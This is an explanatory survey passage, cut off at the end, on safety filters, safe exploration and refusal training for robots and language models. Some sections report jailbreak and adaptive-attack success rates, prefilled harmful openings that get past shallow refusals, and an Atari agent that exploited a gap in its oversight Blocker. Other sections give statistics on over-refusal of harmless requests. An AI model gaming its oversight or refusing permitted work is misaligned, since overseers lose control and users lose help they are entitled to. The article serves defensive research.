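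Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. Before each action, one filter simulated that action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed it only if the car could still come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in any of the five training runs on either task. A second filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It made some mistakes, but the car had fewer violations than with the constrained method CPO or with ordinary training that ended each run at the first violation. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the two unfiltered methods.

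A perfect filter lets the car drive right up to the edge of the viability kernel, so the proof does not guarantee any distance from that edge. The best policy may go as close as the penalised policies in *Safe Value Functions*. A more cautious filter would keep the car further away, but the proof would no longer guarantee the highest possible return.

Perfect filters are also rare. According to Oh and colleagues, exact calculation becomes impractical above about six continuous state variables, and their car had more than 40 observations. A filter can become unsafe when the environment changes in a way its model does not include. Könighofer and colleagues say that their online shield has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer.

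Designers can reasonably rely on a filter when they control the whole machine, have a good model of it and can give it a safe fallback such as stopping. But this reliance is a serious weakness when other people can run the policy without the filter.

### Barriers for generated text

A language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it chooses each token. A filter can act on these states without changing the model's weights. The safety polytope (SaP) defines a safe region bounded by flat surfaces. When a hidden state falls outside the region, an optimisation procedure looks for the nearest point inside, which takes time at every token.

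*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which replaces the safety polytope's flat surfaces with curved ones and its optimisation with a formula. Small neural networks learn to distinguish the hidden states of safe answers from those of unsafe ones, and their outputs serve as barrier functions. If a hidden state violates the barrier condition, the formula gives the smallest shift needed to satisfy it. Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for the safety polytope.

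Tran and colleagues tested four models with nine kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. With BarrierSteer, 0% to 1.3% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 5% to 24% with the safety polytope and 6% to 51% without steering. The team had trained the barriers on the same nine kinds of attack, though with different harmful requests. An adaptive attack is a harder test because it optimises its prompts against the defended model and played no part in training.

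| Model | Adaptive attack success, no steering | With safety polytope | With BarrierSteer | Maths score, no steering | Maths score with BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 67% | 53% | 74% | 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 74% | 70% | 20% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 72% | 76% | 2% | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 62% | 63% | 25% | 25% | 13% |

BarrierSteer helped against the adaptive attack in all four models, but on Gemma more than half the attempts still succeeded, and the result varied greatly between runs. It lowered three of the models' mathematics scores little or not at all, but reduced Qwen's by almost half. The safety polytope reduced Qwen's score by about as much.

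The steering strength determines how quickly a hidden state must return to the safe region. At the default strength of 0.01, the violation must shrink by only about 1% per token, while at a strength of 1 roughly all of it must be removed at once. On Qwen, raising the strength from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. However, it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%.

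Designers can train separate barriers for different dangers and combine them. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 kinds of harm. Qwen's harmfulness rate fell from 23% without steering to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 combined.

BarrierSteer's guarantee applies to hidden states and depends on how accurate the learned barriers are. Tran and colleagues set the required clearance from the boundary to zero, so the method returns states to the safe region but does not keep them away from its edge. Because the method leaves the model's weights unchanged, anyone who can run the model can run it without the filter.

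Singh and colleagues designed a filter that does keep a distance from the toxicity limit. They define clearance as this limit minus the current toxicity score, and choose a minimum clearance and a higher target. The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a quantity that grows to infinity as the clearance approaches the minimum. The clearance must increase when it is below the target, and may fall at a limited rate when it is above.

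In Singh and colleagues' example, the toxicity limit is 0.5, the minimum clearance is 0.1 and the target clearance is 0.3. At a clearance of 0.2, the filter requires it to rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time, whereas an ordinary barrier function would allow it to fall. They prove that, with the filter, the clearance never drops below the target, or below its starting value if that was lower.

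The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, can make corrections of any size and stays in a region where those corrections affect the toxicity score. The simulated model processed only two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. The filter improved the clearance in this simulation, but the clearance sometimes still fell below the minimum because the filter acted in discrete time steps. Singh and colleagues left tests on a real language model to future work.

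## Exploring without entering unsafe states

A shield needs a model of the danger, which a designer may not have when training begins. Without one, the system has to find out for itself which actions are unsafe. It receives no signal about danger until it encounters some, and by then it may hurt someone or break something.

Safe exploration methods get around this by using outside information, which can be an assumption about how quickly safety changes, a set of staged failures, a record of earlier accidents, or a person who recognises danger in time.

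### Growing a safe region from a known starting point

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, tunes a system's settings, such as how strongly a drone corrects its position. It needs at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe. Each trial runs one setting and gives a noisy score, and a setting is unsafe if its true score lies below a threshold. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the scores of untried settings. It also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is small close to past trials and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt may try a setting only if

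predicted score − b × standard deviation ≥ threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0, the predicted score is 0.5 and b is 2. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the left side is 0.1, so the algorithm can try the setting. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the left side is −0.1 and the algorithm can't try it yet. Trials of nearby settings can later lower the standard deviation to 0.2, and if the prediction is still 0.5, the algorithm can then try the setting. The safe region grows outwards from the starting point as this happens.

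Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a version of SafeOpt with b = 2 on a real drone. The algorithm started from a safe but poor controller and found a better one without a failure. At each step, it tries the setting whose score is most uncertain among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region. That setting usually lies on the boundary of the safe region.

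The margin in this rule is b times the standard deviation, in units of the score. It reflects uncertainty about the score, so it shrinks as data arrive. At a standard deviation of 0.2, a setting needs a predicted score of 0.4, but at 0.05 a score of 0.1 is enough. The drone still moved away from the threshold as the margin shrank, because it was maximising the same score that defined safety. If the best performance lies right at the threshold, the algorithm will end up there, so a designer who wants a lasting margin has to raise the threshold.

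### How large b has to be

Theory gives a value of b that keeps every trial safe with a chosen probability. It depends on the data, the noise and a bound on how sharply the true score can vary (technically, its norm in the model's function space). Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that all the earlier implementations they know of use a constant instead, usually 2, and so lose the guarantee.

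*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested each way of setting b in 10,000 simulated runs. The theoretical value was meant to ensure that at most 1% of runs included an unsafe trial.

| How b was set | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant value of 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical value, correct bound on variation | 0 |
| Theoretical value, bound on variation too low | 1,338 |

The theoretical value is safe only if the bound is right, and engineers can't reliably derive the bound from what they know about a machine. If they choose a very high bound to be careful, the algorithm can get stuck because no new setting clears the threshold.

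The same work proposes a rule that needs only the largest possible measurement error and the steepest possible slope of the score:

measured score − largest error − steepest slope × distance ≥ threshold

If a trial scores 0.5 with an error of at most 0.1, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every setting within 0.2 units of that trial is safe. When the limits on the error and the rate of change are both correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting, and b affects only how it explores. Engineers can often estimate the rate of change from physics or a detailed simulation.

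SafeOpt and the slope rule both check points on a grid. This becomes impractical with more than a few settings, so neural network policies need another way to estimate risk.

### Safety critics and recovery policies

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) combines a safety critic with a task policy, which is trained to maximise reward, and a recovery policy, which takes over whenever the critic's estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold.

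The critic and the recovery policy first learn from failures that the designers cause on purpose. In one simulated navigation task, the designers placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. This gave 8,000 steps of data, 455 of which contained a violation. In a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling others, 1,000 steps of such data were enough for the method to perform well. Without this initial training, the method did much worse.

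The critic discounts later failures, so its threshold determines how many steps before a predicted failure the recovery policy takes over. In the navigation task, the discount factor was 0.8 and the threshold 0.3. If the critic estimates a 100% chance of collision, its output is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, when the collision is five steps away and 0.26 when it is six steps away, so the recovery policy takes over at five steps. If the estimated chance is 50%, it takes over at two steps.

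In six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as with the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was 3 times as high. Violations still occurred. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in over 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened, which means the critic had failed to detect the danger.

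Thananjeyan and colleagues did not test the task policy without the recovery policy, and their training method gives it little incentive to avoid unsafe actions. When the recovery policy steps in, the algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's action had caused it. A proposal to drive into a wall is therefore recorded as leading to a safe escape. Without this relabelling the robot rarely completed its task, but relabelling probably leaves the task policy as dependent on protection as the snakes that trained behind a shield.

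A second learner can also produce the staged failures. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023) trained an adversary to cause as many violations as possible in simulation. They then trained a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible, and used the adversary's estimates to decide when the safety policy should take over. Under disturbed actions or altered physics, the agent stayed safe for more than 75% of the maximum run length. Seven other methods had done well without disturbances but mostly deteriorated more under them. Still, 75% would be far too low for a machine that can injure someone.

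### Shields built from past accidents

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that each accident may happen once. Their algorithm, ShieldPPO, stores every catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and forbids it from then on. They tested it in a grid where lava occasionally covered some tiles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava.

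ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only algorithm to learn the best route reliably. All the others repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 runs. Ordinary PPO usually learned not to move. A method designed to avoid risk did the same, and so made even fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables, because once one agent had made a mistake, the other nine could avoid it.

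The table stays outside the network, so further training cannot erase it. But it does not generalise, so an agent that has learned to avoid lava on one tile can still step into lava on the next. The method also assumes that the number of distinct situations is limited and that the agent is told immediately when an action is catastrophic, even if the accident comes many steps later. Shperberg and colleagues did not test their agents without the shield.

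### Human interveners

A human supervisor can prevent an agent's accidents during training, including the first. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a human watch an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

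A catastrophe meant entering the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or dying on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw the agents, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

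An earlier Blocker for Road Runner did not recognise the danger in the top right corner of the screen. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat the first level, where points are easier to get, and after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in that corner to be killed. An agent that gains from an unsafe action in effect searches for gaps in its protection. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

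Another group of agents trained under the same human, but the blocking then stopped and they received only penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score they could earn in a run. Their catastrophes became rare but never stopped. Saunders and colleagues traced the cause in Pong by counting how often the permanently blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe.

| How the agent picks actions | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
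|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent had learned to avoid the danger, but further training kept disturbing what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The results suggest that removing the Blocker would be much safer after training than during it, at least for a danger this simple.

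Human oversight also takes more time as agents get safer. The Blocker for Pong needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. The agent attempted one in every 166 observations, and the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided the danger would attempt a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number would take 110 days.

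*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that most later systems for training robots with human takeovers still rely on an operator to watch and intervene. It instead trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, and keeps a human as the last safeguard.

### When early failures make a system too cautious

The agents that refused to move in the lava grid had the same problem as the robot that learns to stand still instead of crossing a beam. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, using a small simulated island where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into water. Penalties early in training lowered the agent's value estimates for nearly all states, including safe ones far from the water, and it then moved back and forth between a few squares near the start. When the researchers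 added the distance to the nearest water to its input, the agent learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and found the goal.

A designer usually cannot supply that distance, so Mani and colleagues train a network to estimate it. After each run, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps that remained before a failure, or with a maximum value if there was none. The network learns to predict the probability of each number of steps, and the policy receives these probabilities as extra input. Intrinsic fear also learns how near a state is to failure, but it turns its estimate into a penalty. Mani and colleagues add no such penalty, so a state does not lose value just because it is close to danger.

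The table shows results for a simulated hand that had to turn a pen without dropping it. Besides CPO and a Lagrangian method, the researchers tested CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and reducing cost, and Sauté RL, which gives the policy the remaining part of its cost limit as an input.

| Base algorithm | Drops in training | Drops with safety input | Final return | Final return with safety input |
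|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian with industrial-style controller | 6,629 | 5,311 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 | 6,316 | 3,831 | 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 7,893 | 8,800 |

Failures fell by 20% to 31% while returns rose, although the returns varied widely between training runs. In a driving simulator, the extra input raised CPO's success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced collisions by about a quarter. But dropping several thousand pens is acceptable only in simulation. The network also looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it would rate a state as safe if failure were already unavoidable but further away than that.

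### Deciding where the failures happen

If a good simulator exists, the system can practise causing failures and escaping them there. Short-horizon planning with penalties lets it do the same inside a model it has learned itself. Simulation is the easiest way to give the policy its own experience of danger, but the simulator has to reproduce the dangers that matter. Saunders and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for many tasks involving people, whose reactions are hard to simulate.

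Demonstrations of unsafe behaviour suit machines that can fail under supervision without doing much harm, such as a robot arm that touches a soft obstacle at low speed. A few hundred violations may be enough, but they should cover different ways of failing, and the system may also need examples of success. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, found that an agent with fewer than 125 demonstrations in a simple navigation task never learned to reach its goal. Its repeated failures shrank the region it classified as safe until it stayed at the starting point. When the algorithm discarded recent batches of unsuccessful runs, 25 demonstrations were enough.

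Where even one real failure is unacceptable and no simulator is good enough, the protection has to be in place from the first step and stay on. It should also record every action it blocks. In Pong, the agent attempted a catastrophic action 0.012 times per game, which would have meant about 12 catastrophes in 1,000 games without the Blocker. The researchers could measure this without letting any happen.

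## Training language models to refuse

A chatbot can write dangerous text during training without hurting anyone, as long as nobody acts on it, so its developers can let it fail far more often than a robot that works near people. Standard refusal training makes little use of this freedom. The model soon opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, and then gets hardly any practice at stopping a reply that has started badly. As a result, its safety often depends on only the first few words of the reply.

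### The unsafe set and the training signal

Whether a reply is acceptable depends on the request as well as the reply itself. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies requests as harmful or harmless and replies as safe or unsafe, counting refusals as safe. Any safe reply to a harmful request is acceptable, but a reply to a harmless request should be safe without being a refusal. The model gets a reward of 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 otherwise, so refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program gets the same 0 as explaining how to make a poison.

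In practice, the unsafe set is whatever a human rater or a second model labels as harmful, usually following a written policy. Its boundary is much less sharp than the edge of a cliff.

Developers train refusal in two main ways. In imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with refusals. The algorithm raises the probability of each word of the refusal, given the request and the words before it. They usually mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores given to its own replies. Many developers use imitation training first, then reinforcement learning. Some also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply.

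Imitation shows the model only good replies. Reinforcement learning can push down bad ones, but only those that the model actually writes.

### Refusals that are a few words deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta, 330 harmful requests. The model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

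They then tested the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its replies with a stock refusal and let it write the rest, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Starting with "I apologize" reduced it to 14.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" to 2.1%. Google's Gemma-7B gave similar results. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only has to change the opening to make a model appear safe.

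Qi and colleagues found that training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the chat model's replies. They compared the next-word probabilities of the chat and base models at each position in a set of harmful replies. The two models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. If a reply opens without a refusal, the chat model is much more likely to complete it harmfully.

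### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a whole harmful reply is the probability of its first word times the probability of the rest given that word. If the first word has a probability of 50% and the rest follows it 90% of the time, the whole reply has a probability of 45%. Training can reduce this to 0.09% by lowering only the first word's probability, to 0.1%. The model then almost never writes the harmful reply, but if the first word does appear, the rest still follows 90% of the time.

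Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning corrects this. People who write examples for imitation don't write replies that start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never produces harmful text later in a reply, so training never penalises such text. A policy that stays away from a cliff has the same problem, because it gets no more training on what to do at the edge.

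Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, formalises this for reinforcement learning. Young proves that the training signal on each word depends on how much the choice of that word changes the expected harm of the finished reply, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Once the words so far have settled how harmful the reply will be, the training signal on all later words is zero.

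Suppose the expected harm is 48% before the first word. It falls to 1% if that word starts a refusal and rises to 95% if it starts an answer, a change of 47 percentage points either way. If the next word of the answer can only move it to 94% or 96%, the upper limit on how strongly training can push on that word is 47 times lower, other things being equal. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from the base model, which favours leaving the later words as they were. More data or longer training with the same objective would not change this.

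Young also identifies a problem with measuring a refusal's depth by how much the model has changed. All positions in a reply share the same weights, so training the opening also shifts later words in ways unrelated to harm. A large difference between the chat and base models at the hundredth word therefore does not prove that the refusal is deep. A better measure is the probability that the model returns to a refusal from that point.

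For training by imitation, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the best explanation. Language models tend to stay consistent with the text so far, so once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest and has little left to learn from it. The upward gradient on a correct word's logit is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that word, which is 0.98 for a word at 2% and only 0.05 for a word at 95%.

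In Lyu and colleagues' measurements, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful replies. But it levelled off at around 50%, whereas their proof assumes it approaches 100%. At 50%, training still pushes the model with half its maximum strength. Much of that push probably teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another, which would not make it safer.

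*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation of why refusals are shallow. Early words influence the prediction of every later word, so the weights behind them receive a training signal from many positions. This signal weakens for words further along the reply. The same would apply to any text a model learns from, yet models do learn from the later parts of long mathematical solutions, so fading signals are unlikely to be the main reason why refusals in particular are shallow.

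### Training a model to recover

One remedy is to add the missing situations to the training data. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model was trained to refuse at once. The other half of the time, the reply already contained the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model was trained to break off and refuse. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

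They applied this to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. With five harmful tokens already in the reply, the share of harmful results fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model lost little usefulness, as its win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions went from 51.8% to 49.5%. Computer-optimised prompts designed to prevent refusals still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%, and fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the protection. The reported tests used at most 40 harmful tokens, well within the range used in training, so they do not show whether the model would recover after several hundred.

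Young derives what such training should achieve in theory. Young adds a penalty to the training objective, applied at every position, for failing to write a word that begins a recovery, such as "Sorry". After the point where the harm is settled, a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of such a word by e^β.

| Chance of a recovery word before training | Strength of the penalty at that position | Chance after training |
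|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 60% |
| 1% | 1.85 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 1.5% |

The second row shows what remains of a penalty of 5 at the hundredth word if the penalty shrinks by 1% per word. The third row shows the main obstacle. A base model may almost never abandon a harmful text once it is far into it, so the penalty has to be very strong. A stronger penalty moves the model further from the base model, which may reduce its fluency or knowledge. The calculation also assumes that training can set the probabilities at each position separately, which a real network cannot do exactly.

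In harmful contexts, Bach and colleagues look for tokens that the base model scores higher than the chat model does, which are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. They treat these tokens as a sign of unfinished safety training and lower the scores of the 100 most affected at each position. The table shows how often four models harmfully completed a reply that had a harmful opening.

| Model | Before | After |
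|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general tests hardly changed. Bach and colleagues report both methods only for Llama-2-7B, where Qi and colleagues' recovery examples did almost as well, at 0.8%. The newer models started out much worse than Llama-2 and stayed worse, so success on Llama-2 is weak evidence of success on them.

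A fixed set of examples can also miss a particular model's weak points. Lyu and colleagues point out that a reply can turn harmful even after a long, proper refusal. They therefore insert harmful text at several random places in a refusal, find the place where the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and train the model to return to the refusal from there.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can go wrong long before the first word of the reply. Zhang and colleagues call a point in the reasoning unsafe if a harmful answer has become highly likely from there. The model can still turn back, unlike a car that can no longer stop in time, but it has to learn to do so. Their method collects such points from the model's own mistakes:

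1. The model reasons about a request while a second model labels each token as safe or unsafe.
2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the algorithm cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores it.
3. Later, the model has to continue from the stored text, and it earns a reward only if the final answer is safe.
4. New mistakes push out the oldest ones, so the store keeps up with the model as it changes.

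Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 requests, half of them harmless. The models became more robust, especially to kinds of harmful prompts that were not in the training data, and kept their skill at mathematics.

Recovery training also restores the training signal on prompts that the model always refuses. When the model has to continue from a bad start, some answers recover and others fail, so their rewards differ again.

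Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, begin the model's reasoning with flawed thoughts during training. For harmful requests, these are unsafe thoughts taken from another model. For harmless requests, they are needlessly cautious thoughts, which the model has to overcome to earn the reward. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, this raised safety scores on average by 12.3% on plainly harmful requests and by 21.0% on disguised ones. It also raised the helpfulness score on harmless requests that look harmful by 7.8%. The gains appeared even when the reasoning began normally. The number and length of the flawed openings in the data determine the balance between safety and caution.

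### Starting during pretraining

Refusal training usually comes after the model has learned to write from an enormous body of text. Some developers intervene earlier by removing or rewriting harmful documents. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. Questions about what a drug does counted as harmless, while questions about which drug causes a given injury counted as harmful.

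Removing every text that went from an injury to a drug still left the model able to work out the answer from texts that went from a drug to an injury. It gave harmful answers in 30.6% of cases when the reply got past its opening. Rewriting the harmful texts as warnings left the figure at 43.0%. Removing every mention of an injury brought it close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

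They instead make safety checks part of the text the model learns from. A small classifier labels pieces of the pretraining documents, each up to about 100 words long, as safe or unsafe, and the researchers insert the label after each piece. The text ends after an unsafe label. The model therefore learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it is unsafe. Refusal training later uses the same format. In the invented world, this reduced harmful answers to 7.6%, with 75% accuracy on harmless questions.

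A new check follows about every hundred words, so the safety margin of such a model does not depend on its opening words. Up to about a hundred words of harmful text can still appear between checks, which may be too much if the dangerous part is short.

Li and colleagues also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. It resisted attempts to get past its refusals better than a model that had learned the checks only at the end. It also recognised 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the other model. A slightly larger share of its warnings were false, and it raised about 31 more false alarms for every 1,000 unsafe replies. The advantage held for models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, which are all small by current standards. It disappeared after fine-tuning by people who controlled both the data and the way the model ran.

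*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds a training stage between pretraining and refusal training. The base model writes documents about harmful requests and ordinary tasks, with headings such as "possible consequences" and "best feasible path", and is then trained on the accepted documents. For example, when the request is to steal someone's password, the best feasible path leads to legitimate account recovery. The training is meant to make the model answer safely using the same kind of reasoning it uses to complete a task.

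### Over-refusal

A model trained to refuse anything close to a harmful request also refuses harmless requests that resemble one. This is called over-refusal, and it is like a robot taking detours because its penalty zone is too large.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem measured both sides of this trade-off in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026). They trained three base models by imitation, by imitation with written reasoning before each decision, and with a preference method called ORPO. They tested the models on 420 harmful requests in several styles, 2,000 disguised harmful requests, and 250 harmless requests that look harmful.

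| Model and training | Harmful answers, mixed requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 66% | 56% | 6% |
| Imitation | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 7% | 45% | 43% |
| Preference training | 1% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 72% | 59% | 0% |
| Imitation | 31% | 44% | 36% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 8% | 39% | 1% |
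| Preference training | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 33% | 51% | 17% |
| Imitation | 7% | 35% | 62% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 4% | 37% | 24% |
| Preference training | 4% | 19% | 32% |

Plain imitation produced the most over-refusal in all three models and still failed to block many disguised harmful requests, which suggests that the models had learned to react to alarming words. This kind of over-refusal adds very little safety. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in every model and almost eliminated it in Gemma, but hardly helped against disguised requests. Preference training gave by far the best protection against disguised requests, but models trained this way still refused about a third of the harmless requests.

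The preference method needed paired replies and so used different prompts, which means the training method may not account for the whole difference. The over-refusal figures come from searching for typical refusal phrases, which can miscount partly helpful answers. The harmless requests were chosen to look harmful, so a rate of 32% on this test does not mean the model refuses a third of everyday questions.

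*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) attributes over-refusal to reasoning that only predicts whether to refuse. A model that stops at the first alarming interpretation of an ambiguous question may refuse a harmless request. The paper proposes competing rewards that encourage the model to explore risky readings of a request and then return to a safe final answer. This resembles recovery training, in which a model practises approaching the unsafe set and returning from it.

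### Grading the answer by severity

OpenAI trained its earlier model o3 to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, but trained GPT-5 to focus on whether its answer is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the more suspicious one. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the neutral prompt, but pointed to safety standards and offered other help.

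The method, called safe-completion training, begins with imitation. A model reads the written safety policy and produces an example reply, and the trained model then learns to give that reply without seeing the policy. It can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A serious violation gets a safety score of 0, and a mild one gets an intermediate score. Offering useful alternatives counts as helpful, even if the model declines the request itself. The table gives an example with invented scores.

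| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a bare refusal is the only safe choice, it beats the dangerous instructions by just 0.10. The safe overview raises this margin to 0.60, so making safe replies more helpful also strengthens the push away from serious harm. Near the boundary, however, the formula gives the safe overview no advantage. The overview with slightly too much detail earns the most because its extra helpfulness outweighs the mild violation. To prevent this, the designer would have to give that reply a safety score below 0.67.

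Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled test of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. One exception was malicious requests about illegal activities, where it gave unsafe answers slightly more often, though they were probably less severe. On malicious requests overall, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4.

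GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled test, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and the share they rated as clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

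## Pushing down harmful answers and harmful internal states

Once a model has learned to refuse, reinforcement learning hardly pushes against harmful text. A trainer can avoid this by pushing directly against harmful answers from a dataset. Some methods lower the probability of these answers, and others change the hidden states from which the model produces them. Either way, the push continues after the behaviour has become rare. But lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, which may also be harmful.

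### The margin in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on a request x with two answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. In safety training, y⁺ is usually a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

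π(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y, and π₀ is the same probability in a copy frozen before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. The DPO margin is log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), and the term in square brackets is how much this margin has grown since training began. Each unit added to the margin multiplies the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's by about 2.7.

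The loss depends on nothing but this gap, so it cannot distinguish the two outcomes in the table, which assumes a β of 0.1.

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the refusal | −0.1 | −2 | −0.1 |
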